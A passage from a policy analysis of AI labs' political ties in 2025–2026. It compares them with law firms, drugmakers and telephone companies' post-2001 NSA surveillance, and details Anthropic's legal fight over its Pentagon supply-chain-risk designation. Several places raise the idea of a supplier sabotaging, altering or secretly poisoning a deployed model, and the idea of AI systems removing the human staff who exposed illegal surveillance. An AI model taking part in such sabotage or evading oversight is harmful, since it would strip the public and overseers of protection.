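The most relevant study concerns tariff exemptions in Trump's first term. When Trump put tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018, companies could apply for exemptions, and officials had wide freedom to grant or refuse them. In *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, Veljko Fotak and colleagues examined about 7,000 applications, of which around 15% succeeded. Giving substantially more to Republicans raised a company's chance to about one in five, and giving more to Democrats lowered it to about one in ten. Companies that give to Republicans might differ in other ways that helped them, but lobbying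 skill doesn't easily explain why giving to Democrats lowered a company's chance.

These results seem to differ largely because some officials had more discretion than others. Connections were worth a lot where one man could decide nearly everything, as in Indonesia, or where officials could quickly grant exemptions and rescues with little review. Connections to Cheney had no detectable value. If discretion is the reason, connections should have become more valuable in 2025, when officials gained more of it over chip exports, federal land and financial support.

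The value of political connections is hard to measure for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI because they had no publicly traded shares in 2025. Nvidia did, and on July 15, the first trading day after it announced that it could sell the H20 chip in China again, its shares rose about 4%. That added some $160 billion to its value, while the broader market barely moved. Shares in AMD rose about 6% because the change helped AMD as well, though its chief executive had no comparable meeting in the news to Jensen Huang's with Trump. Investors were reacting to a change in policy, and one day's prices can't show how much of that change was due to Huang.

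In July 2025, the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Musk's xAI agreements with the same $200 million ceiling. Musk had spent $351 million on politics, Google and OpenAI's Sam Altman had each given $1 million to the inauguration, and Anthropic had given $50,000. Four companies are too few for a statistical test, and the ceiling was not the most valuable part of the deal. Still, the ceilings did not rise with the donations, as they might have if the administration had been trading contracts for money.

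### Lobbying during a quarrel

Spending on lobbyists does not reliably measure a company's closeness to the White House. OpenAI had the president's goodwill, but it spent slightly less than Anthropic in 2025, and in the first half of 2026 it spent $2.2 million compared with Anthropic's $3.5 million.

Anthropic's lobbying spending grew fastest during its dispute with the Pentagon. In the first quarter of 2025 it spent $360,000, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). A year later, in the quarter when the Pentagon labeled it a supply-chain risk, it spent more than four times as much. Its filing for that quarter lists military procurement and "Supply Chain Risk and Acceptable Use Policy" among the subjects it raised with Congress and the White House. The dispute was about the acceptable use policy, which sets rules on what customers may do with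 Anthropic's models. The company's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the next quarter adds the Commerce and Treasury Departments to the offices it contacted.

Anthropic had been hedging politically for some time. Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* describes how it hired both Republican-linked and Democratic-linked lobbying firms. In August 2025 it offered its models to all three branches of government for $1, but David Sacks still accused it of "fear-mongering" later that year. The article's headline figure, a 511% rise in spending during Trump's second term, is misleading because it starts from early 2024, when Biden was president. In April 2026 Anthropic also set up an employee-funded PAC to support candidates of both parties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates*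 (2026).

A company colluding with the White House would have little need to pay Democrats' former aides to win over Congress. Anthropic seems to be acting like any large supplier that has lost a customer's favor and wants it back, or wants Congress to step in. Its quarrel with the government was probably not the only reason its lobbying increased, since its revenue was growing even faster and OpenAI also set lobbying records.

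None of this rules out collusion by the companies that got along with Trump. An agreement to keep someone in power illegally might cost almost nothing. A chief executive could promise a president over dinner, without a lobbyist, to loosen a model's safeguards or pass on users' data. A company with that kind of access might even spend less on lobbying.

Important favors can also be missing from the spending figures. Issue One alleges that the White House intervened to spare Mark Zuckerberg and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, from testifying at a Senate hearing on child safety in July 2026. If so, that is a more direct example of weakened oversight than an extra million dollars in a quarterly filing. Some paid help also goes unreported. Bloomberg Government found that a large lobbying firm advises a defense AI company on its message but has not registered to lobby for it, so the fees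 stay private.

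## What earlier partnerships and other industries show

For the most part, AI companies kept no more distance from President Biden than from Trump, and other industries kept no more distance from Trump than AI companies did. This suggests that nothing peculiar to AI drew the companies and the government together in 2025. But after 2001, telephone companies moved from routinely helping the government to taking part in secret surveillance outside the process Congress had laid down, even though they didn't depend heavily on the government.

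### The same companies under Biden

In July 2023 Biden brought seven companies to the White House, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. They promised to have independent experts do some of the testing before release, and to guard their model weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) mentions no penalty for a company that broke its promises. Biden could present the promises as progress before Congress had passed anything, and the companies helped set the first standards for their own conduct. Anyone worried about regulatory capture had as much reason to object to this arrangement as to many of the 2025 deals.

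A year later OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, an office in the Commerce Department, access to their major new models before and after release. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced this in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The Trump administration renamed the office but kept the agreements. It renegotiated them to fit the AI Action Plan and added Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Companies that accommodate whoever is in power would likely cooperate with both administrations in this way.

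Six days before leaving office, Biden also told the Defense and Energy Departments each to look for at least three sites on federal land where private companies could build data centers for frontier AI. *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025) would have made developers pay the full cost, including a market rent, and supply enough new clean power to match their electricity use hour by hour. They would also have had to let the Commerce Department evaluate the models they developed there, and to offer those models to the government for national security work. Under these terms, the government would have leased land to the same labs whose models it bought and evaluated for safety.

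Biden tried to limit this dependence. Officials had to hold an open competition and ask the attorney general how their choices would affect the AI market. They were supposed to accept at least one bid from a group of smaller firms if any such bid was good enough. As far as feasible, developers had to supply their models in a way that prevented "vendor lock-in," so that agencies could switch suppliers. The two departments could relax many of these conditions if they thought national security required it. Trump revoked the order in July 2025, so the protections were never tested. His own order on data centers kept the land leases but had weaker rules on competition.

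In *The Big AI State*, a policy brief from the research institute Data & Society, Chen notes the continuity between Biden and Trump on land. Trump's program for exporting American AI also runs through a group of officials that Biden set up in June 2024. Chen thinks Trump has gone much further than earlier presidents in organizing the industry, although the public money was still modest in January 2026.

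Oversight changed more. Biden's White House worked with the labs while his Federal Trade Commission examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Google's and Amazon's large investments in Anthropic, which shows that a government can be a company's partner and still investigate it. When the commission's chair was about to leave in January 2025, Lazzaro (2025), in *Race to build more AI infrastructure dominates tech*, expected such deals to face less scrutiny.

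### Gifts and compliments

Critics often cite the inauguration gifts of 2025 as a break with the past. The amounts did rise sharply.

| Donor | Trump, 2017 | Biden, 2021 | Trump, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $58,000 | $276,000 | $1 million |
| Microsoft | $500,000 | $500,000 | $1 million |
| Facebook, later Meta | Reportedly nothing | Reportedly nothing | $1 million |
| All donors | $107 million | $62 million | $239 million |

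Nearly every kind of donor gave more in 2025. Amazon's gift was about 0.45% of Biden's inaugural fund and 0.42% of Trump's 2025 fund, so Amazon hardly stood out more than before. Google's share fell from about 0.55% to 0.42%. The figures for Amazon and Facebook in earlier years come from Michigan Public (2024), and the 2025 total comes from Al Arabiya's *Trump inauguration raised record $239 million* (2025).

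Companies had also made million-dollar gifts to earlier inaugurations. The Dispatch's *Claims About Donations to Trump's Inaugural Fund Are Missing Context* lists Pfizer, Boeing, AT&T and Bank of America among the companies that gave that much to Biden's. Microsoft gave $2.1 million to Barack Obama's second inauguration in 2013, more than twice what it gave to Trump's in 2025. Personal gifts from the heads of technology companies, such as Altman and Cook, were newer.

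The companies' leaders also thanked Trump in a way they had not thanked Biden. After a dinner in September 2025, the White House published remarks by nine executives in *President Trump, Tech Leaders Unite to Power American AI Dominance* (2025). Eight of them thanked or credited Trump or his administration. Altman called him "a pro-business, pro-innovation President," and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin was grateful that the administration was "supporting our companies instead of fighting with them." The ninth, Mark Zuckerberg, was quoted only on investment. Trump told his guests, "We're making it very easy for you" to get electricity and permits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Basks in Tech Leaders’ Spending Vows at White House Dinner* (2025).

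The White House presumably chose the most flattering remarks. Still, its 2023 announcement quoted no executives, and Biden's staff used it to promise to keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities. Praise is easy for a chief executive to give and doesn't commit the company to anything, but this praise does suggest that by 2025 executives thought they needed the president's personal favor, whereas earlier they had dealt mostly with federal agencies.

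### What other industries gave Trump

Law firms had far more reason than AI labs to fear Trump. In March 2025 he ordered agencies to end their contracts with Paul Weiss, a large New York firm, take away its security clearance and restrict its access to federal buildings. Fortune (2025) reported that he dropped the order about a week later, after the firm made concessions that included $40 million of free legal work for causes his administration supported. According to Axios (2025), the firm argued that the concessions were small compared with the clients and staff it could lose by fighting. Its 2024 revenue was about $2.6 billion, so the promised work was worth about 1.5% of a year's revenue.

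Eight more firms made deals by mid-April, promising about $112 million each on average, more than Paul Weiss had. The nine deals totaled $940 million. Axios observed that Trump was getting bigger concessions with less leverage. Each firm that gave in presumably made the threat more believable to the next.

Four other firms sued, and Bloomberg Government's *Trump-Targeted Law Firms Seek to Extend Win Streak in DC Appeal* reports that four lower courts struck down the orders against them as unconstitutional. The firms that settled had made concessions to escape the kind of threats that these judges found illegal. In March 2026 the Justice Department said it would drop its appeals, but the appeals court then let it continue, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push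 to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* (2026) reported that the department made little progress when it argued the case that May.

The law firms that made deals with Trump did not become loyal allies. By June 2025 they were changing little to meet their commitments, which Bloomberg Law (2025) attributed partly to the vagueness of the deals. Later that summer some were taking cases against the administration, according to the ABA Journal's *What pro bono is BigLaw providing under Trump deals?*. People who see such ties as ordinary accommodation would predict this shallow loyalty. But the threats against law firms seem to have discouraged the biggest ones from challenging the administration in court. Masnick (2026), in *To Dodge A Fight With Trump, Law Firms Cut Deals*, cites the legal writer David Lat's finding that these firms were mostly absent from lawsuits against Trump's policies. Scaring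 lawyers away from such cases weakens a protection that every other industry, including AI, relies on.

Media companies had similar trouble. In July 2025 Paramount, which owned the broadcaster CBS, agreed to pay $16 million to settle a lawsuit Trump had brought over the editing of an interview with Kamala Harris, his opponent in 2024. Many lawyers thought the suit was weak. Paramount also needed the Federal Communications Commission's approval for its $8 billion merger with Skydance, and got it about three weeks after the settlement. Paramount denied that the settlement was connected to the merger.

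In September Trump announced a 100% tariff on imported brand-name drugs. Five days later Pfizer agreed to cut some of its American prices and received a three-year reprieve from tariffs. Pfizer kept the specific terms confidential, so the public knows less about this deal than about most of the AI deals.

The government's closest tie was with MP Materials, a mining company and the largest American producer of rare earths, the metals used in powerful magnets. In July the Pentagon paid $400 million for 15% of the company, becoming its biggest shareholder. According to Chen, the Pentagon also guaranteed a minimum price for some of the company's products and promised to buy magnets from its new factory for ten years at about double the market rate. The United States imports about 80% of the rare earths it uses, so the Pentagon could not easily find another domestic supplier. MP Materials would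 also have trouble finding another customer on such terms. This deal came much closer to mutual dependence than any AI lab's 2025 contract did, but a magnet factory seems unlikely to help anyone hold on to power.

In each of these cases, the president or his appointees could decide something valuable for one company at a time. This suggests that companies behaved as they did more because of the presidency than because of AI. The AI labs fared better than most because they received new benefits in 2025, while the law firms mainly made concessions to avoid harm. The industries overlap, which makes the comparison slightly less clear. For example, Skydance's chief executive, David Ellison, is the son of the co-founder of Oracle, OpenAI's partner in Stargate.

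The labs behaved like everyone else, which is only partly reassuring. A president who can get $100 million of free work from a law firm might also ask a lab for something, and a lab could give him much more than legal advice.

### How telephone companies came to help with illegal surveillance

Telephone companies had close and mostly lawful ties with the government long before 2001. They sold it services, needed its licenses and had to help carry out court-approved wiretaps. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, intelligence agencies generally needed an order from a special secret court to wiretap people in the United States.

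In October 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush authorized the National Security Agency (NSA) to skip that step. His lawyers argued that his wartime powers overrode the 1978 law. The agency began intercepting international calls and emails when it suspected a link to terrorism, even if one party was in the United States. It also collected records of who called whom within the country. The traffic ran through the companies' equipment, so the NSA needed their help. Officials sent them letters saying that the president had authorized the work and, in almost every case, that the attorney general considered it lawful.

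AT&T was especially helpful. In 2015 The New York Times and ProPublica published documents in which the NSA praised the company's "extreme willingness to help" and reminded staff visiting its buildings, "This is a partnership, not a contractual relationship." The NSA spent $188.9 million on its main program with AT&T in 2011, less than 0.2% of the company's revenue that year. By then Congress had given much of the surveillance a legal basis, but the figure suggests AT&T could always have afforded to lose the NSA as a customer. A national emergency, a long habit of helping and a letter promising that everything was legal seem to have been enough to secure the company's help.

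This is a problem for the five-step argument, in which mutual dependence comes before illegal cooperation, and for anyone who finds the labs' small federal revenue reassuring. The telephone case fits part of the definition of collusion, because officials secretly gained a power that the law had denied them. But the executives had been told the program was lawful, and nobody has shown that Bush used it to stay in office.

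Qwest, which served much of the western United States, refused to give the NSA call records. USA Today reported in May 2006 that the company had doubted it was legal to do so without a court order. The NSA reportedly suggested that refusing could hurt Qwest's chances of getting classified work. Anthropic set a similar limit on domestic surveillance in 2026.

Qwest's former chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, claimed in court papers that the NSA had made an improper request in February 2001, more than six months before the September 11 attacks, and had then denied Qwest contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars because he refused. He had a strong motive to say this. Prosecutors had charged him with selling shares while he knew that Qwest was likely to miss its financial targets, and he wanted to show that he had been expecting secret contracts. The judge kept most of the classified evidence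 out of the trial, and in 2007 a jury convicted him of insider trading. No court decided whether the NSA had retaliated. Qwest survived its refusal, but the program continued with other companies' help.

### Which checks failed, and who exposed the program

The secret court could do little at first, because officials told only its presiding judge about the program. They also briefed a few leaders in Congress and barred them from discussing it with their staff. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller protested in a handwritten letter to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not evaluate what he had heard. He kept a sealed copy in case he later needed to prove he had objected.

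A single Justice Department lawyer, John Yoo, wrote the first legal opinions supporting the program. Government inspectors later called this reliance on one person "extraordinary and inappropriate." His successors found serious flaws in his reasoning, and in March 2004 the acting attorney general, James Comey, refused to certify the program again. Bush renewed it anyway with his White House counsel's signature, and the companies kept cooperating. Comey, the director of the FBI and several others then prepared to resign, and Bush gave way on the part they objected to most. The public didn't learn of their threat until three years later.

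Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, had meanwhile called The New York Times. The newspaper held its story for about a year at the administration's request and published it in December 2005. The next month Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, took documents to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group. The documents described a locked room in a San Francisco building where AT&T was copying internet traffic for the NSA.

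Customers soon filed about 40 lawsuits against the companies. One federal privacy law sets minimum damages of $1,000 for each person harmed, so a ruling that covered 10 million customers would have cost at least $10 billion. In July 2006 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case against AT&T, although the government insisted that the case would reveal state secrets.

In July 2008, Congress passed a law requiring judges to dismiss these cases if the attorney general certified that a company had received written assurance that the surveillance was lawful. The Senate approved it by 69 votes to 28. The courts dismissed the lawsuits, and no judge ruled on whether the companies had broken the law.

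This weakens the claim that executives will hesitate to help a president break the law because his opponents may punish them later. Democrats controlled both houses of Congress in 2008, and Obama, who became president six months later, voted for the law. The law did put the surveillance under more court supervision, so Congress eventually restored part of the check that Bush had removed. But companies also learned from it that a letter from the government could protect them even after they were found out.

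We can't infer from one notorious case how often partnerships of this kind go wrong. The law firms and drugmakers of 2025 also made news because their deals were striking, and nobody has counted the companies that quietly refused or were never asked. But in the telephone case, after the formal checks had failed, officials willing to resign, a lawyer with a guilty conscience and a technician who understood the wiring stopped or exposed the surveillance. Bush's program could not run without people like them. If AI systems had done the legal reviews and maintained the equipment, Comey's threat to resign would have carried less weight, and Klein might never have seen the room.

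## What happened when companies and the administration fell out

Qwest's dispute with the NSA was secret, so outsiders can't be certain what consequences the company faced for its refusal. Two later disputes were mostly public. In June 2025 Trump threatened to cancel Elon Musk's government contracts, and in February 2026 his administration tried to cut Anthropic off from the whole federal government and from every company that supplies the military.

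If the ties between a company and the administration were ordinary accommodation, they should survive a falling-out, with the company losing some business. If the two sides depended on each other, that dependence should push them to reconcile. If the administration was coercing the company, its punishment should go well beyond the contract in dispute.

### Trump threatens Musk's contracts

Musk left his White House job at the end of May 2025 and soon called Trump's tax and spending bill a "disgusting abomination." On June 5 Trump wrote that the easiest way to save billions was to end Musk's subsidies and contracts. Musk answered that his rocket company, SpaceX, would start retiring Dragon, the capsule that takes NASA's astronauts to the International Space Station. He also agreed with a post calling for Trump's impeachment. Shares in Tesla, his car company, fell 14% that day, cutting its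 market value by about $150 billion. By the evening Musk had withdrawn the threat to retire Dragon.

Trump didn't carry out his threat either. The White House had the Pentagon and NASA list SpaceX's contracts, worth about $22 billion. The Wall Street Journal reported in July that officials had found most of them too important to cancel, and no major cancellation became public. Trump did sign the bill, which ended tax credits for buyers of electric cars. Ending the credits hurt Tesla, but it also hurt other carmakers, and Republicans had planned it before the quarrel.

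NASA had no good alternative to Dragon. Boeing's rival capsule had returned without its crew in 2024 because NASA did not trust it to carry them. SpaceX expected revenue of about $15.5 billion in 2025, and Musk said about $1.1 billion of it, or 7%, would come from NASA. SpaceX also earned a lot from the Pentagon, but its largest business was selling satellite internet service. Trump and Musk had each threatened something that would have hurt both sides, and each backed down, as you would expect when two sides depend on each other.

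Dependence does not explain well why the Pentagon gave xAI, Musk's AI lab, the same award as three competitors on July 14. This was less than six weeks after the threats and nine days after Musk announced he was starting a political party. Officials could easily have dropped xAI and kept the other three. Perhaps nobody at the Pentagon wanted to hold up a purchase over the president's temper, or perhaps they expected the two men to make up.

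Besides rockets, Musk had money to offer. On June 27, while the quarrel continued, he gave $5 million to MAGA Inc., which supports Trump, and $5 million to each of two committees that work to elect Republicans to Congress. In late July Trump wrote that he wanted Musk's companies to thrive. The two men shook hands at a memorial service in September, a few days before the government announced its 42-cent deal for Grok. In November Musk dined at the White House, and Trump again nominated Musk's associate Jared Isaacman to run NASA. He had withdrawn Isaacman's first nomination just before the quarrel.

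The government's dependence on SpaceX probably protected the company, with some help from Musk's money, while xAI may not have needed protecting. Musk and Trump fell out over a budget bill, and Musk endorsed removing Trump from office, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they had a settled plan to hold power together. But the same dependence would have made it hard to cancel SpaceX's contracts even if the company had broken the law, because officials lacked alternatives. This matters more for AI now than it did in 2025, because SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, making the lab part of a company the government can hardly do without.

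### What the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, based mostly on facts that neither side contested.

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under a contract with fewer restrictions than ordinary customers face. They could use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its chatbot service for staff, and told Anthropic to remove the remaining restrictions and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

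Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to fight without human control, since a mistake could kill people. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that the law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully buy location records from a data broker. A team of analysts could use them to follow a few hundred people, but a model might be able to profile millions.

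The Pentagon thought that elected leaders and the law, not a supplier, should set the limits. It also worried about how a supplier's limits would work in practice. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company in real time when they needed an exception. Then an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record identified the operation as the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use. Still, a commander planning a raid would have good reason not to want a supplier weighing in on it.

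On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities." He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses." If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, its partners or any other agency, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats contradict each other, because one treats Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

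Amodei refused publicly on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon six months to phase them out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help with the transition. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. That order would have barred military contractors from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

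The Pentagon was free to stop buying Claude, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. If the Pentagon had done no more than stop buying, this would have been an ordinary commercial disagreement. But the ban on unrelated business used the Pentagon's buying power over thousands of other companies to punish one that had refused a contract term, and the government later admitted in court that no law allowed the ban.

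### How much the punishment hurt

The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies complied within days and began removing Claude. State Department staff received an internal message to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP." More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about being associated with it. A partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they stayed in force, would cut its defense-related revenue by 50% to 100% and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

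Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports the company's claim that the designation had already cost it billions. The figure in the California ruling is a forecast of losses, which is easier to believe than billions already lost, because Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on March 26, less than a month after Trump's post. Anthropic kept growing rapidly, taking in almost four times as much from July to September 2026 as in all of 2025.

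The government told Lin that this growth showed the company had suffered no real stigma. She gave the argument little weight because most of the growth came after she had intervened. We can't tell how many customers would have left if she hadn't. A smaller lab, or one whose customers were mostly defense contractors, might have failed before a court intervened.

### Two designations under two laws

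Hegseth designated Anthropic under two different laws, and the company had to challenge each in a different court.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense law written in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously alter or "otherwise subvert" a national security system | Sabotage, maliciously alter, extract data from or "otherwise manipulate" information technology |
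| Which court hears the challenge | A federal trial court, here in California | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Result | Judge Lin struck it down on August 27, 2026 | The court upheld it, 2–1, on September 25, 2026 |

Two weeks after Lin suspended one designation, three judges in Washington refused to suspend the other (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). As a result, from April onward the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on Pentagon contracts, but other agencies could use it, and so could contractors in their private business.

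### Why the California judge found retaliation

The First Amendment forbids the government from punishing people for what they say about public questions. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the punishment would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the punishment. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same if Anthropic had kept quiet.

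The first two were fairly easy to show. Amodei had written and spoken publicly about autonomous weapons and surveillance, which are plainly matters of public concern, and the government did not dispute that its measures could silence people. The two sides disagreed about motive. The government's lawyers said that the Pentagon had lost trust in Anthropic because it refused a contract term, and would have lost that trust even without any public statements.

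Lin did not believe them. Anthropic's restrictions had been in force for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. Nobody had recorded a supply-chain concern until the disagreement became public. In his announcement, Hegseth complained of Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric," and Michael wrote in the memorandum justifying the designation that the risk grew when the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press.

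Michael wrote that four-page memorandum one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Pentagon rules required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael did it himself while negotiating with Anthropic. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Michael would probably not have been in a hurry to sign a contract with Anthropic if he had really expected it to sabotage American weapons.

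The government also failed to support its technical case. Michael had warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off or change it during a battle. Anthropic gave evidence that it can't reach, alter or even watch a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government did not rebut this evidence. It then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version, but conceded that Claude was in itself no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

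Lin also ruled that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before punishing it. She held that a supplier who openly insists on contract terms is not "an adversary" planning sabotage. She rejected the company's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

### Why the appeals court disagreed

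The judges in Washington were reviewing only the exclusion under the 2018 law, not Trump's post or Hegseth's boycott. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, and these had stopped the model from doing things government users asked for. Katsas also thought the question about the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

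The crucial issue was the meaning of "manipulate." Anthropic argued that the word must mean something hostile because it appears in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function." Katsas read it neutrally, as skillfully controlling something. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade group, quotes his conclusion that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." On this reading, a company that trains a model to refuse some requests is controlling how it operates so as to deny a function to the user, even if the company's intentions are good.

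Katsas dismissed the First Amendment claim because he thought the Pentagon was responding to Anthropic's refusal of an essential term, not to its support for AI regulation. He replied to the point that Anthropic can't alter an installed model by saying that the Pentagon will want newer versions, and that Anthropic shapes each of them in training.

Katsas is right that a military needs to know whether its tools will work, and courts are poorly placed to second-guess its judgment about that. But his definition is too broad. Every frontier lab trains its models to refuse some requests. If that is enough to make a supplier a risk, the law covers every lab, and the defense secretary can choose which one to punish.

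Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant deliberate, deceptive acts by people with bad aims, not a contractor's honest enforcement of terms that the government dislikes. Bot Mutiny reports her warning that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Republican presidents had appointed all three judges, so the disagreement did not follow party lines.

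The two rulings are less contradictory than they look. Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law, which requires an adversary. The government had likewise argued in early September that the designations were separate actions, so Lin's decision did not settle the other case, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The judges' views of the motive are much harder to reconcile. Some of the difference may be because Lin considered the angry posts and the boycott as well as the paperwork. But Hegseth signed both designations on the same day, after the same quarrel, so it would be strange if his motive was retaliation in one and protecting the troops in the other.

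### Where the case stands

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). In its petition, Anthropic warned that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*).

By November 20, the court had not decided whether to do so. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that it probably would. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, but they suggest that the September ruling may not be final. The government was expected to appeal Lin's decision, according to Axios' *Judge blocks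 Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

Anthropic remains shut out of Pentagon work for now. The courts protected most of its business but not the disputed contract. The Pentagon got much of what it wanted before any judge had ruled on whether its actions were legal.

### Who took the work, and on what terms

The Pentagon had no trouble finding replacements. xAI had agreed to "all lawful uses" in classified systems a few days before Hegseth's deadline. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of his order. In April Google reportedly accepted classified use for any lawful government purpose, and in May the Pentagon announced agreements with more companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia.

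OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons but had protected against them differently. Its contract allowed all lawful purposes and referred to existing laws and Pentagon policies that limit surveillance and the use of autonomous weapons. The models would run only in the cloud, not on weapons, and OpenAI would keep its own safety systems and involve staff with security clearances. After heavy criticism, Sam Altman admitted the company had rushed. Within days, OpenAI added a clause against intentionally using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans and said intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement.

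In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's protections as "safety theater." He was hardly neutral, but the two companies' terms did differ. Anthropic wanted two limits that would hold whatever the government's lawyers decided, while OpenAI's first version relied mostly on existing law, which the government gets to interpret first. A promise to help only with lawful work would not have stopped the telephone companies from assisting with warrantless surveillance after 2001, because the government had told them it was lawful.

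OpenAI's later clause makes the punishment of Anthropic harder to justify. The Pentagon accepted a written limit on domestic surveillance from OpenAI in early March, so it is hard to see why a similar request from Anthropic had been a threat to national security the week before. The wording differs, and perhaps the word "intentionally" in OpenAI's clause gave officials the flexibility they wanted. The simpler explanation is that Hegseth objected to Anthropic's defiance more than to its terms.

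Competition therefore did half of what people hoped by keeping the government from depending on a single lab, so Anthropic's refusal did not leave the military without AI. But as Davidson had feared, competition also weakened the refusal, which could have changed the Pentagon's terms only if the other labs had refused too.

But Anthropic may have been harder to replace than Hegseth suggested. The Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude. In April Anthropic showed officials a new model, Mythos, which was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Amodei was soon discussing it with the White House, and news reports said that the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun using it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government did not explain why it was working on such things with a supposed saboteur. Mythos did more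 to bring the two sides back together than Anthropic's arguments about safety had.

### Who supported Anthropic

Rival labs took the contracts, but many of their employees sided with Anthropic, and staff from OpenAI and Google supported it in both courts in a personal capacity. OpenAI said publicly that the Pentagon should not have designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Microsoft, which sells Claude to its own customers, filed a brief for Anthropic in California. The D.C. Circuit opinion lists no frontier lab in its own name among Anthropic's supporters.

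That list is still broad, and includes 149 former judges, retired military leaders, former defense secretary Leon Panetta, the American Civil Liberties Union and a group of Catholic theologians. In California, the libertarian Cato Institute and Chamber of Progress, which counts OpenAI as a partner, joined the free-speech group that filed the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). In Washington, the government had one outside supporter, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, which is close to Trump.

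The trade associations had practical reasons for joining in. TechNet (2026), in a brief with other industry groups, argued that the designation imposed heavy compliance costs on companies that had no part in the dispute. Many of these companies had built Claude into products they sold to the government and did not know what they now had to remove. Trade groups also let companies object to the president's conduct without doing so alone, which may have made them less afraid of being treated as Anthropic was.

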